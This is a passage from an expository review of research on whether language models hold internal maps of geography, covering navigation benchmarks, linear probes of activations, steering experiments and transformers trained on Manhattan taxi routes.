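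*LimoBench* (2026) tested models from late 2026 on street-level questions, without maps or other tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 11.5% correctly, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4% and GPT-6 Luna 3.1%. Setting Luna to reason for longer raised its score only to 4.3% and took nearly five times as long. Direction was the only type of question on which the models consistently got any answers exactly right, with 20% for Luna and 40% for Gemini. Exact scoring gives no credit for near misses, but these scores are still too low to justify relying on a model's memory alone for local navigation. Models improved generally between 2023 and 2026 but still lack reliable street-level knowledge.

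Models can give wrong answers about distance for reasons other than missing geographic information. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on 506 wards (electoral districts) in English cities and their surroundings. They asked whether one ward was close to, far from, north of or next to another, and then asked the opposite. To pass their consistency test, a model had to answer both questions in a pair correctly, such as "Is Prescot west of Todmorden?" and "Is Prescot east of Todmorden?"

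Flipping a coin for every answer would get 50% of the questions and 25% of the pairs right, while always saying yes would get 50% of the questions but none of the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B got 55% of the questions and 26% of the pairs, which is hardly better than the coin. Qwen3-1.7B got 49% of the questions and 0.3% of the pairs, so it was giving nearly the same answer regardless of the question. Llama did much better when it could choose among three named wards, getting 72% of the questions and 49% of the pairs. It may be easier to pick the closest of three places than to decide whether one place is close.

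Part of the difficulty is that "close" is ambiguous. Radouane and colleagues counted two wards as close if they were less than about 48 km apart, but they didn't tell the models this. They then estimated the distance at which each model switched from "close" to "far". In the yes-or-no questions, Llama switched at about 17 km, and when the researchers scored it by that threshold, its accuracy on distance rose from 62% to 70%. Some of its errors therefore came from using a stricter threshold than the researchers did, and few walkers would call 48 km close.

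In a further test, the researchers included the coordinates, the distance, the direction as an angle and the definition of "close" in the question, so a model could answer about distance just by comparing two of the numbers it was given. The best average gain in accuracy was about 2 percentage points, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed near 50%. These were small models that answered without written reasoning, and a larger one would probably manage the comparison. But the result shows that a model can fail a geography question for reasons unrelated to how well it represents geography.

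### Directions

Some questions about direction require no knowledge of real places. If you walk along the east shore of a lake, the lake is to your west, but on the east shore of an island, the sea is to your east. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,760 questions, made from six scenes like these by varying the compass directions, the person (I, you, she and so on) and the means of travel, from hiking to unicycling. Guessing at random among the eight compass directions would get 12.5% right.

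OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, did best with 92%. The best model in an earlier version of the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had scored 60%. Most of o1's errors came from a scene set on a road, where it scored 55%. If each scene had an equal share of the questions, it scored about 99% on the other five. Cohn and Blackwell say their wording of the road scene was ambiguous, because a model could take the question to be about which way the road runs. GPT-4.5 got every question right except the road questions, all of which it got wrong, usually by naming a direction along the road. They suspect that GPT-4.5's training data contained their questions.

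Accuracy also varied with the means of travel and the choice of "he" or "she", although neither affects the answer. This is a good reason to doubt that the weaker models worked from the layout of the scene. It is less reason to doubt it of o1, which made few errors outside the road scene.

Real places add another difficulty that also affects people. Reno is north-west of San Diego, but most Americans asked for the direction say north-east. Nevada lies east of California, but California's coast slants so far to the south-east that San Diego is further east than Reno. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, found in three experiments that people strongly tend to shift their estimate of the direction between two places towards the direction between the regions that contain them.

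Their explanation is that people store locations in a hierarchy. Someone remembers where Reno is within Nevada, where San Diego is within California, and where the two states are relative to each other. Because the cities are in different states, the person doesn't store the direction from San Diego to Reno and instead infers it from the positions of the states. This saves memory and usually gives the right answer.

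Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistake of judging the direction between two places from the positions of the regions that contain them. On questions where the regions suggest the wrong answer, GPT-4 got 32.9% right, GPT-3.5 15.7% and Llama 2 7.1%. On the other questions, all three scored above 85%. Random guessing among eight directions would get 12.5% right, so Llama 2's lower score shows a bias towards wrong answers.

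The models may store places in a hierarchy, as Stevens and Coupe proposed for people. They may also have learned the mistake from people who made it in writing, or they may be repeating the common statement that Nevada is east of California. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and they come from only 14 questions put to models that are now old.

In the Reno question, a model may have the information it needs but not use it. Reno is at about 39.5° N, 119.8° W and San Diego is at 32.7° N, 117.2° W, so Reno is further west. A model that writes down both pairs of coordinates and compares them will get the direction right, even if its immediate answer would be wrong.

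### Places withheld from training

Tests on real cities rarely show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the training data. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* by training models on places they chose and withholding others. They used a language model to extract phrases about location, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. This gave them more than 220,000 pairs of coordinates and descriptions for each city.

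They divided each city into a grid, with cells about 550 m across in Los Angeles and 1.2 km across in London, and withheld a random 20% of the cells from training. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B to describe a given location. Asking about locations from the training set tests memory. To describe a location in a withheld cell, a model has to infer what is nearby from descriptions of other places, which tests generalisation.

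The researchers gave the models the location in several formats. One was ordinary text, such as "34.062403, -118.372775". Nearby places can look very different in this format, since 33.999999 and 34.000000 are about 10 cm apart on the ground but share only their first digit. Another format was a continuous encoding, a list of 144 numbers that a fixed formula computes from the coordinates so that nearby places get similar lists. The formula contains no information about either city. A third format was the label of the grid cell, which does not indicate which cells are neighbours.

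Chu and colleagues scored the descriptions by their similarity in meaning to what the hosts had written. Text scored higher than the continuous encoding in five of the six combinations of model and city on locations from the training set, but the continuous encoding scored higher in all six in withheld cells. Its largest lead there was for GPT-OSS in Los Angeles, 0.552 against 0.533, and its smallest was 0.002. Copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 in Los Angeles, and descriptions picked at random scored about 0.44 in the memory test for that city.

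So the format changed how well the models generalised, but not by much. Models given text coordinates also beat the copying method in all six cases, so they had learned something about the layout of each city beyond repeating the nearest example. Models given grid labels did worse than copying, much as GPT-5 failed with the three-word addresses. The advantage of the continuous encoding tended to be larger further from the training locations, where there is less to copy.

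Similar wording doesn't prove that the geography is correct, because "close to restaurants" fits much of London. The researchers therefore used the generated descriptions as extra training data for a separate model, which had to find the location a description referred to. Only descriptions from the continuous encoding produced a statistically significant improvement. With them, the share of locations that fell within the model's top 1% of the city's area rose by 0.63 percentage points.

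A small demonstration in the study comes closest to the kind of question a walker would ask. Chu and colleagues picked seven points in withheld areas and had versions of Gemma 4 complete a sentence giving each point's distance to Los Angeles International Airport. The table shows the answers in miles.

| Straight-line distance | No extra training | Text coordinates | Grid label | Continuous encoding |
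|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 14.1 | 15 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 7.3 | 23.1 | 15 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 9.6 | 15.1 | 15 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 14.0 | 18.1 | 20 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 14.0 | 15.1 | 30 | 14 | 25 |
| 18.0 | 18.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 21.3 | 15.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 24 |

The continuous encoding came closest for three of the seven points, and its answers mostly rose with the true distance. The grid label had the smallest average error, 4.7 miles against 5.6, but its answers hardly changed from place to place. A model can get a respectable average error by always naming a middling distance, so the average can mislead. Seven hand-picked points and fairly small models are not enough to show which format is best for distance.

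With text coordinates and with the continuous encoding, every answer was too high. Chu and colleagues suggest that the models learned driving distances, because Airbnb hosts usually describe how far it is by road. The researchers measured in a straight line. That difference could explain an answer of 18 miles when the correct distance was 14, but hardly an answer of 15 when it was 1.3. The version without extra training also overestimated six of the seven distances, so the listings can't be the whole reason, though it may have learned the same habit from other text. Comparing the answers with real driving distances would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, some of these answers are wrong as straight-line distances but closer to what a traveller needs.

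## Maps of the Earth inside language models

Researchers look at a model's activations to find out whether its answers are based on an internal map. Most of this work uses probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from those activations.

### How a probe reads a location

Researchers start with a long list of places whose coordinates they know, and then:

1. They run one name, such as "Caspian Sea", through the model.
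2. They save the activation at the name's last token, because by then the model has processed the entire name. They do this separately for each layer.
3. They repeat this for every place on the list and set some of the places aside.
4. They find the formula that best turns the activations of the remaining places into latitudes and longitudes.
5. They apply the formula to the places they set aside and compare the results with the true coordinates.

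The probe's formula is a weighted sum. If an activation held only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, the formula for latitude might be 10 + 20a₁ − 5a₂, and a town with the activation (2, 1) would get a latitude of 45°. For the smallest Llama-2 model, a probe needs 4,096 weights for latitude and another 4,096 for longitude.

With that many weights, a probe can fit its training places partly by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

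Ŵ = arg min ‖Y − AW‖² + μ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + μI)⁻¹AᵀY

A is a table with one row for each training place and one column for each number in the activation. Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes in two columns. W is any candidate table of weights, and AW contains the coordinates predicted with those weights. ‖Y − AW‖² is the sum of the squared errors, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and μ is a positive number that sets how much large weights count against a candidate. Ŵ is the W that makes the total smallest, which is what "arg min" means. The expression on the right calculates Ŵ directly. In it, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a new place with activation a, the probe predicts the coordinates aŴ.

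The usual score for a probe is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a test place's true latitude (or longitude), ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average over the test places. A perfect probe scores 1. Giving every place the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

### What Gurnee and Tegmark found

The founding result comes from three lists of places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The places range from the Canary Islands to the Borden Avenue Bridge. For the world list, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, which excludes most minor hills. They also changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be a state's name, although the model still reads "Iowa" first.

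The table shows R² for the Llama-2 models, 60% of the way through their layers.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better throughout. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, an older family of models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models did clearly worse than Llama-2, and the two researchers suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. Adding "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the place name made almost no difference to accuracy, but adding ten random tokens lowered it.

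For the 70B model, replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible probe, a small neural network, raised R² on the world list only from 0.911 to 0.926 and lowered it for New York from 0.359 to 0.312. Since the weighted sum does about as well, the information must already be in a fairly simple form.

With an R² of 0.91, the typical error is still about 30% of the spread of the places around their average. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the result for the 7B model and found a median error of about 760 km, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. A map with errors that large can't help find the start of a 6 km path. The New York scores are a better guide to local knowledge, and they are low.

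The internal map probably isn't the only source of a model's answers. GPT-4o's coordinates for St Anne's Column in Innsbruck were typically within about 300 m of its true location, though the comparison is loose because GPT-4o is a newer and different model. A model can also recall the digits of a coordinate from its training text, and a probe on the place name alone might not detect that.

### Coordinates or a list of countries

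A probe can also score well on a model that has no map. Suppose the activations contained one number for each country, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. The probe could give the number for France a latitude weight of 46 and the number for Japan a weight of 36. With longitude weights set the same way, it would put every French town in the middle of France, and a plot of the results would look like a map of the world. But the activations would only encode which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned the countries' locations from its own training data.

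Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. Barenholtz tested it by giving each test place the average coordinates of the training places in its country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. So a high R² alone can't show whether a model encodes a map or only which country each place is in.

To test whether their probes relied only on country membership, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country out of the training data and then tested the probes on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the 70B model, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to the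 others but not at the right coordinates. A probe that relied only on country membership could not get the relative position right. Gurnee and Tegmark still call the evidence weak, because the model might also store membership of larger regions, and a number for "Scandinavia" would help to place Norway. When they left out one New York borough at a time, the share rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random guessing.

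Barenholtz added a comparison with static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers that reflects which other words a word tends to appear with, and it is the same in every sentence. For place names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors. A second kind, the entity vector, represents a single Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have separate vectors. The table compares probes on the same 5,984 test places. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within a country, for latitude and longitude.

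| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Averaged word vectors get more than half of Llama's R² without any processing of the name. Barenholtz found that the vectors for eastern place names tend to resemble those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western ones resemble those for the names of American universities. No single similarity gives a coordinate, but a probe can combine thousands of them to estimate one.

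Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe cannot by itself show that a model represents the world and not just associations between words, though the results do not rule this out. The comparison weakens the case for such a representation somewhat less than R² suggests. Entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large, and they have an advantage because someone has already identified the right place for each one. Llama is also more accurate than either.

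Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that country membership could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² fell to nearly zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had apparently missed some local geography, presumably because getting the country right does most to reduce the error of a probe for the whole world. When Barenholtz also removed what word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. These remaining correlations are better evidence of a map than the headline scores, because neither country membership nor these simple word vectors can account for them.

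### What shape the map has

An explanation of how such maps arise comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

P_ij = P_i · P_j · C(d_ij)

P_ij is the probability that the names i and j appear close together in a text, P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each name separately, d_ij is the distance between the places, and C is some function of that distance. For word vectors trained on such text, they prove that in an idealised case with evenly spaced places, the main components of the vectors are waves across the map, and the longest waves are the strongest. One component might go from a high value on the west coast of the United States to a low value on the east coast,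 and a weaker one might rise and fall several times in between.

Because real places are not evenly spaced, Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves for the 48 contiguous states numerically, using only the distances between the states. They found similar patterns in word vectors and in the activations of a language model. A suitable sum of these waves comes close to a straight line, which explains how a straight-line formula can recover locations from a map that is a curved sheet.

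They also explain why a model can form a map even when the text has gaps. When they deleted all the statistics on how often the names of two months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words also indicate the season. For example, "ski" occurs with "December" more often than with "August". They argue that geography works the same way. A model could still roughly place a village that no text mentions together with its neighbours, using words such as "fjord" or "vineyard" that occur with the village's name.

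Latitude and longitude are an awkward way to describe a round planet. Two points on the equator at 179° E and 179° W are about 220 km apart, but their longitudes differ by 358 degrees. A short online post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, gets around this by training a probe to predict three coordinates for a point on a sphere:

x = cos φ · cos λ, y = cos φ · sin λ, z = sin φ

φ is the latitude and λ the longitude on a sphere of radius 1. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the places came from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. On places not used to train the probe, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This figure understates the error for the full list because it leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places, whose country the model could not identify.

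The result does not mean that the model stores a globe instead of a flat map. If activations contain many waves of different lengths, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of position. That includes latitude, x, y and z, as well as longitude apart from its jump at 180°. A probe could therefore find both flat-map and globe coordinates in the same activations. Finding them also wouldn't show whether models *use* a globe when they work out distances, which is the post's question.

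In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether embedding models represent longitude as a circle. These models, used mainly for search engines, turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and the method needs only those lists. The researchers subtract the list for one place from the list for a place at the opposite end of a scale to get a direction, then score every other place by how closely its list points that way. With two such pairs and a Google model, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. Scores for some places were far off, including the Statue of Liberty. The researchers suspect this error comes from the statue's many replicas or from the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" in its name.

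The test of the circle divided cities into three arcs and ranked the cities in each. The correlation with the true order was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.93 from Tokyo to Manhattan. The last arc is the informative one because it crosses the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180° E to 180° W. If the model's longitudes lay on an open line with its ends in the Pacific, Los Angeles would be further from Tokyo than Manhattan is, and the American cities would tend to be ranked in reverse.

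The high correlation is therefore evidence against an open line. But it does not establish that there is a circle, because texts may link Asia more closely to Los Angeles than to New York, and three well-ordered arcs may not form a smooth ring. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular longitude, and they are working on a more direct test. Their results also come from the outputs of embedding models, and a chatbot's activations may look different.

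A curved map would help explain why probes fail another of Barenholtz's tests. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probes' training data, every probe did worse on the missing continents than if it had given every place the average coordinates. For Llama-2 7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the median longitude error for the Americas was about 150 degrees.

A probe can fail on a continent left out of its training data even if the model's map is complete. For example, a model could store longitude as a perfect circle, using the two numbers sin λ and cos λ. If researchers train a linear probe on places spread evenly between 90° W and 90° E, the best fit ignores the cosine and calculates longitude as 73° × sin λ. The probe then places 45° E at 52° E, which is close, but it also places 135° E, in western Japan, at 52° E. The model's activations for the two places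 differ because their cosines have opposite signs, but the probe doesn't use the cosine. However, no probe has yet shown that a single map connects the continents.

The shape of a model's map may also depend on the task it is trained on. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on different geometric questions about the same kind of world represented it in different shapes. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, angles produced a sheet, and compass directions produced separate clusters. Probes could still read the coordinates from most of these networks. Networks trained on two tasks at once developed more regular structures. Language models train on text that involves many kinds of geographic question, so this result gives some reason to expect their maps to be fairly regular.

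### Does the model use the map?

A probe can work well even if the model never uses the information the probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence that the model does use it comes from individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found that these neurons' values tracked the locations of cities and natural landmarks, though nobody had trained the neurons to do so.

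Gurnee and Tegmark then fixed such neurons at zero, one at a time, while Llama-2 7B processed Wikipedia articles, and looked for the words that became hardest to predict. For one neuron, most were "Europe" or similar words, as in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For another, most were climate codes and temperatures, which depend on latitude. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to predictions about regions and climates. But they list only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, and none requires the model to predict the distance or direction between two places.

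Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, made the first systematic attempt to change the map and watch the answers. They used two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a probe and then adjusted a city's activation in small steps:

h_new = h − ∂L/∂h

Here h is the activation, L is the error of the probe's prediction, and ∂L/∂h gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Subtracting this gradient from h moves the probe's prediction towards the city's true coordinates, and adding it moves the prediction away.

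In one experiment, researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved the earlier activations towards the city's true coordinates and less accurate when they moved them away. Random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

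In the other experiment, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. Taking 80 steps towards the true coordinates raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while 80 steps in the opposite direction lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so adding geographic information hardly helped, but removing it made almost all its answers wrong.

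That explanation is not very convincing. If accuracy fell by about 50 points to nearly zero, GPT-Neo was getting about half of the countries wrong at the start, so there was plenty of room for better coordinates to raise accuracy. The collapse also has another simple explanation. Steps towards the true coordinates stop when the probe's error reaches zero, but steps away from them can go much further and may produce activations unlike any that the model normally computes, which would make almost any answer worse.

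*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares changing a model's activations in a straight line with changing them along the curved surface on which its normal activations lie. Only the straight path passed through unnatural mixtures of answers. If a model's map of the Earth is a curved sheet, moving a city's representation in a straight line is likely to take it off the sheet.

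Country questions are also a poor test of whether a model uses coordinates. When Barenholtz removed country membership from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia, the probe's R² for coordinates fell almost to zero, so the two kinds of information overlap heavily. If the same is true of GPT-Neo, changing the coordinates in a city's activation also changes which country the activation indicates, and the model's answer could change even if it never uses the coordinates. The small shift from Asia to South America in the Tokyo experiment could therefore come from either the coordinates or the country information.

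Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the true countries, although both models were trained only to predict what people write. Williams's other objection is that they did not make the comparison with word statistics that Williams proposes, so the effect may come from those statistics rather than from geography.

The objection about scoring probably matters little here, since people who write about a city usually put it in the correct country. The missing comparison with word statistics is the more serious problem, because Barenholtz's results show how much geography such statistics contain.

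A few later experiments have come closer to testing distance and direction. The clearest result concerns objects in an imagined scene rather than places on the Earth. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found a three-dimensional space in a model's activations that matched the positions of objects in a described scene. When the researchers moved an object within that space and asked the model where it was, the answer matched the new position in all 100 cases each for "above", "below" and "left". Out of 100 cases each, it matched in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". The researchers suspect that "in front of" is harder to isolate because it consists of several tokens. However, a model that relied on a single three-dimensional layout should handle "behind" about as well as "in front", so the layout can't be the whole mechanism.

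*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) applies a related technique to real places in the United Kingdom. The model completes a sentence of the form "[place] is near the city of", and then the same sentence with "near" replaced by a distance, from five to a thousand miles. The researchers copy activations from the first sentence into the second and measure how far the predicted cities shift towards those predicted for the first. This can locate the parts of the model where a phrase about distance affects the prediction, but it does not test whether the model calculates a distance from two stored positions.

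*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) likewise says that studies of models' internal mechanisms have rarely dealt with spatial reasoning. None of these experiments has moved one town's position inside a model and then asked for its distance and direction from several others. That would directly test whether the model uses a map. If it does, all the answers should change together and remain consistent, as they did in the program that subtracted the villages' positions.

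## Maps built from descriptions and routes

A walker who knows the way from a car park to a hut, and from the hut to a lake, can often work out a direct route from the car park to the lake. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that animals do this with a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places are arranged. The map lets an animal plan routes it has never taken. A language model would need something similar to help with a path it reads about for the first time.

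### Positions or links

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) distinguish two ways of storing a map built from descriptions or routes. Suppose a hut is 3 km east of a car park and a lake is 4 km north of the hut.

One way is to use a shared coordinate system. If the car park is at (0, 0), the hut at (3, 0) and the lake at (3, 4), the straight-line distance from the car park to the lake is √(3² + 4²) = 5 km, and the direction is about 37° east of north. The hut's position is needed to place the lake, but not to calculate this distance or direction.

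The other way is to store only the two links, "car park to hut, 3 km east" and "hut to lake, 4 km north". The system works out where the lake is relative to the car park only when somebody asks. It finds the chain of links and adds them as vectors, which gives the same straight-line distance of 5 km. It can also add the lengths of the links to get a route distance of 7 km via the hut, which the coordinates alone don't give.

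The system of links is easier to correct than the coordinate system. Suppose the hut is really 3 km *west* of the car park. In the system of links, correcting one link is enough, and the lake moves with the hut to 37° west of north. In the coordinate system, correcting only the hut leaves the lake at (3, 4), which is now 6 km too far east. But answering a question from a long chain of links takes more work, and an error in any link ends up in the answer.

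### A street map from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find out whether a network builds a map from routes. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on journeys through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N NW E". The networks got no coordinates or street names. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

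The researchers took the starts and destinations from real taxi rides and generated three kinds of route between intersections: shortest routes, shortest routes with the street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained a separate network on each kind. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, the networks produced routes that used only real streets 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of examples.

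However, legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place alike. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both arrive at the same corner with the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are then open to both. If L(s) is the set of continuations that a network accepts after route s, a network with a correct map must satisfy

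L(s₁) = L(s₂)

for any two routes s₁ and s₂ that end at the same corner with the same destination. In practice the researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of such pairs that the network treats alike. A second score, distinction recall, measures how well the network separates two situations that really are different.

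They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The last four columns of the table give the share of journeys that stayed valid.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
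| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The networks that were best at finding short routes performed very poorly when detours replaced one turn in ten. The network trained on random walks performed well with all but the most frequent detours, but it still failed the compression test half the time.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by that network's routes. They generated 6,400 journeys and drew the streets needed to make sense of them, using real streets wherever possible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether a network with a good map could produce similar faults by making occasional errors, the researchers added random errors to correct journeys at the network's error rate. The map drawn from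 those journeys was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect this from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn was right for the new position in more than half of the trials. The activations also carried information about which intersection each street leads to.

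They attribute the impossible streets to the network losing track of the taxi's location, even though its map is good. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with activations of 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, an overlapping one can replace it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary training routes and 5.4% in the test, but 57% of the journeys that left the street map did so at one of them.

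Slips of this kind are not random, which may be why the comparison with random errors misled Vafa and colleagues. If the network repeatedly confuses the same two intersections, its mistakes can produce a consistent false street.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that the network's errors come partly from losing track of its location, but a score of 0.69 leaves much unexplained. The explanation also applies only to the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, only 13% and 17% of intersections passed the same reading test, so the original conclusion still holds for them.

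The random-walk network combined links between intersections with a pattern in its activations that tracked the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this pattern, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of long journeys that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. The researchers could also read latitude and longitude from the network, with an R² of 0.99, but did not show that the network used them.

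Results also depend on the design of the network and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi experiment with test journeys that required planning no further ahead than the training routes did. Adding layers to the network improved the results substantially, but widening the layers hardly helped.

### From planets and taxis to language models

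Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should have been able to generalize correctly from such examples. The formulas that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of data.

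The network may still have had a model of orbits. Kepler described orbits accurately as ellipses without using forces, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the reason for the network's failure remained unclear. But the experiment does show that a network's ability to answer one kind of question accurately may not help it answer another kind about the same objects. Similarly, a network could predict the usual route to a summit but be no use for finding another way down.

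The same researchers found that, in board games and simple position-tracking tasks, networks tended to group situations with the same legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues also found this grouping in the taxi network, alongside an accurate map. The grouping limited the damage when the network mistook one intersection for another, because a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the right one too.

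The taxi and planet networks were small and trained on one kind of data, so their scores don't show how well ChatGPT can navigate Manhattan. A large language model is also trained on street names, addresses and travel writing, and it can write out its working. But testing its routes alone still wouldn't show whether it has a good map, because a model can produce nearly perfect routes without one and impossible routes despite having one.

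The effect of the training routes may also carry over to hill walking, though nobody has tested this on real hill routes. Training on aimless routes produced a far better map than training on shortest routes, probably because the aimless ones covered more streets in more combinations. Guidebooks mostly describe the recommended way up a hill, so a model that learned from them could be least reliable when a walker has strayed from the path.

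There is some direct evidence that language models can give correct answers without a consistent model of the situation. Vafa and colleagues (2024) also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21. The highest score was 0.53, from a Qwen 1.5 model. These models are now old, and the puzzles tested seating arrangements rather than street maps.

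### An invented region

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained an existing small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text about an imaginary region. The region was 100 by 100 km, with a road along every kilometre line and 1,024 named places. In the first stage, the training text gave the distance and direction from one place to another, but no coordinates. Because the places were invented, the model could not have read about them before.

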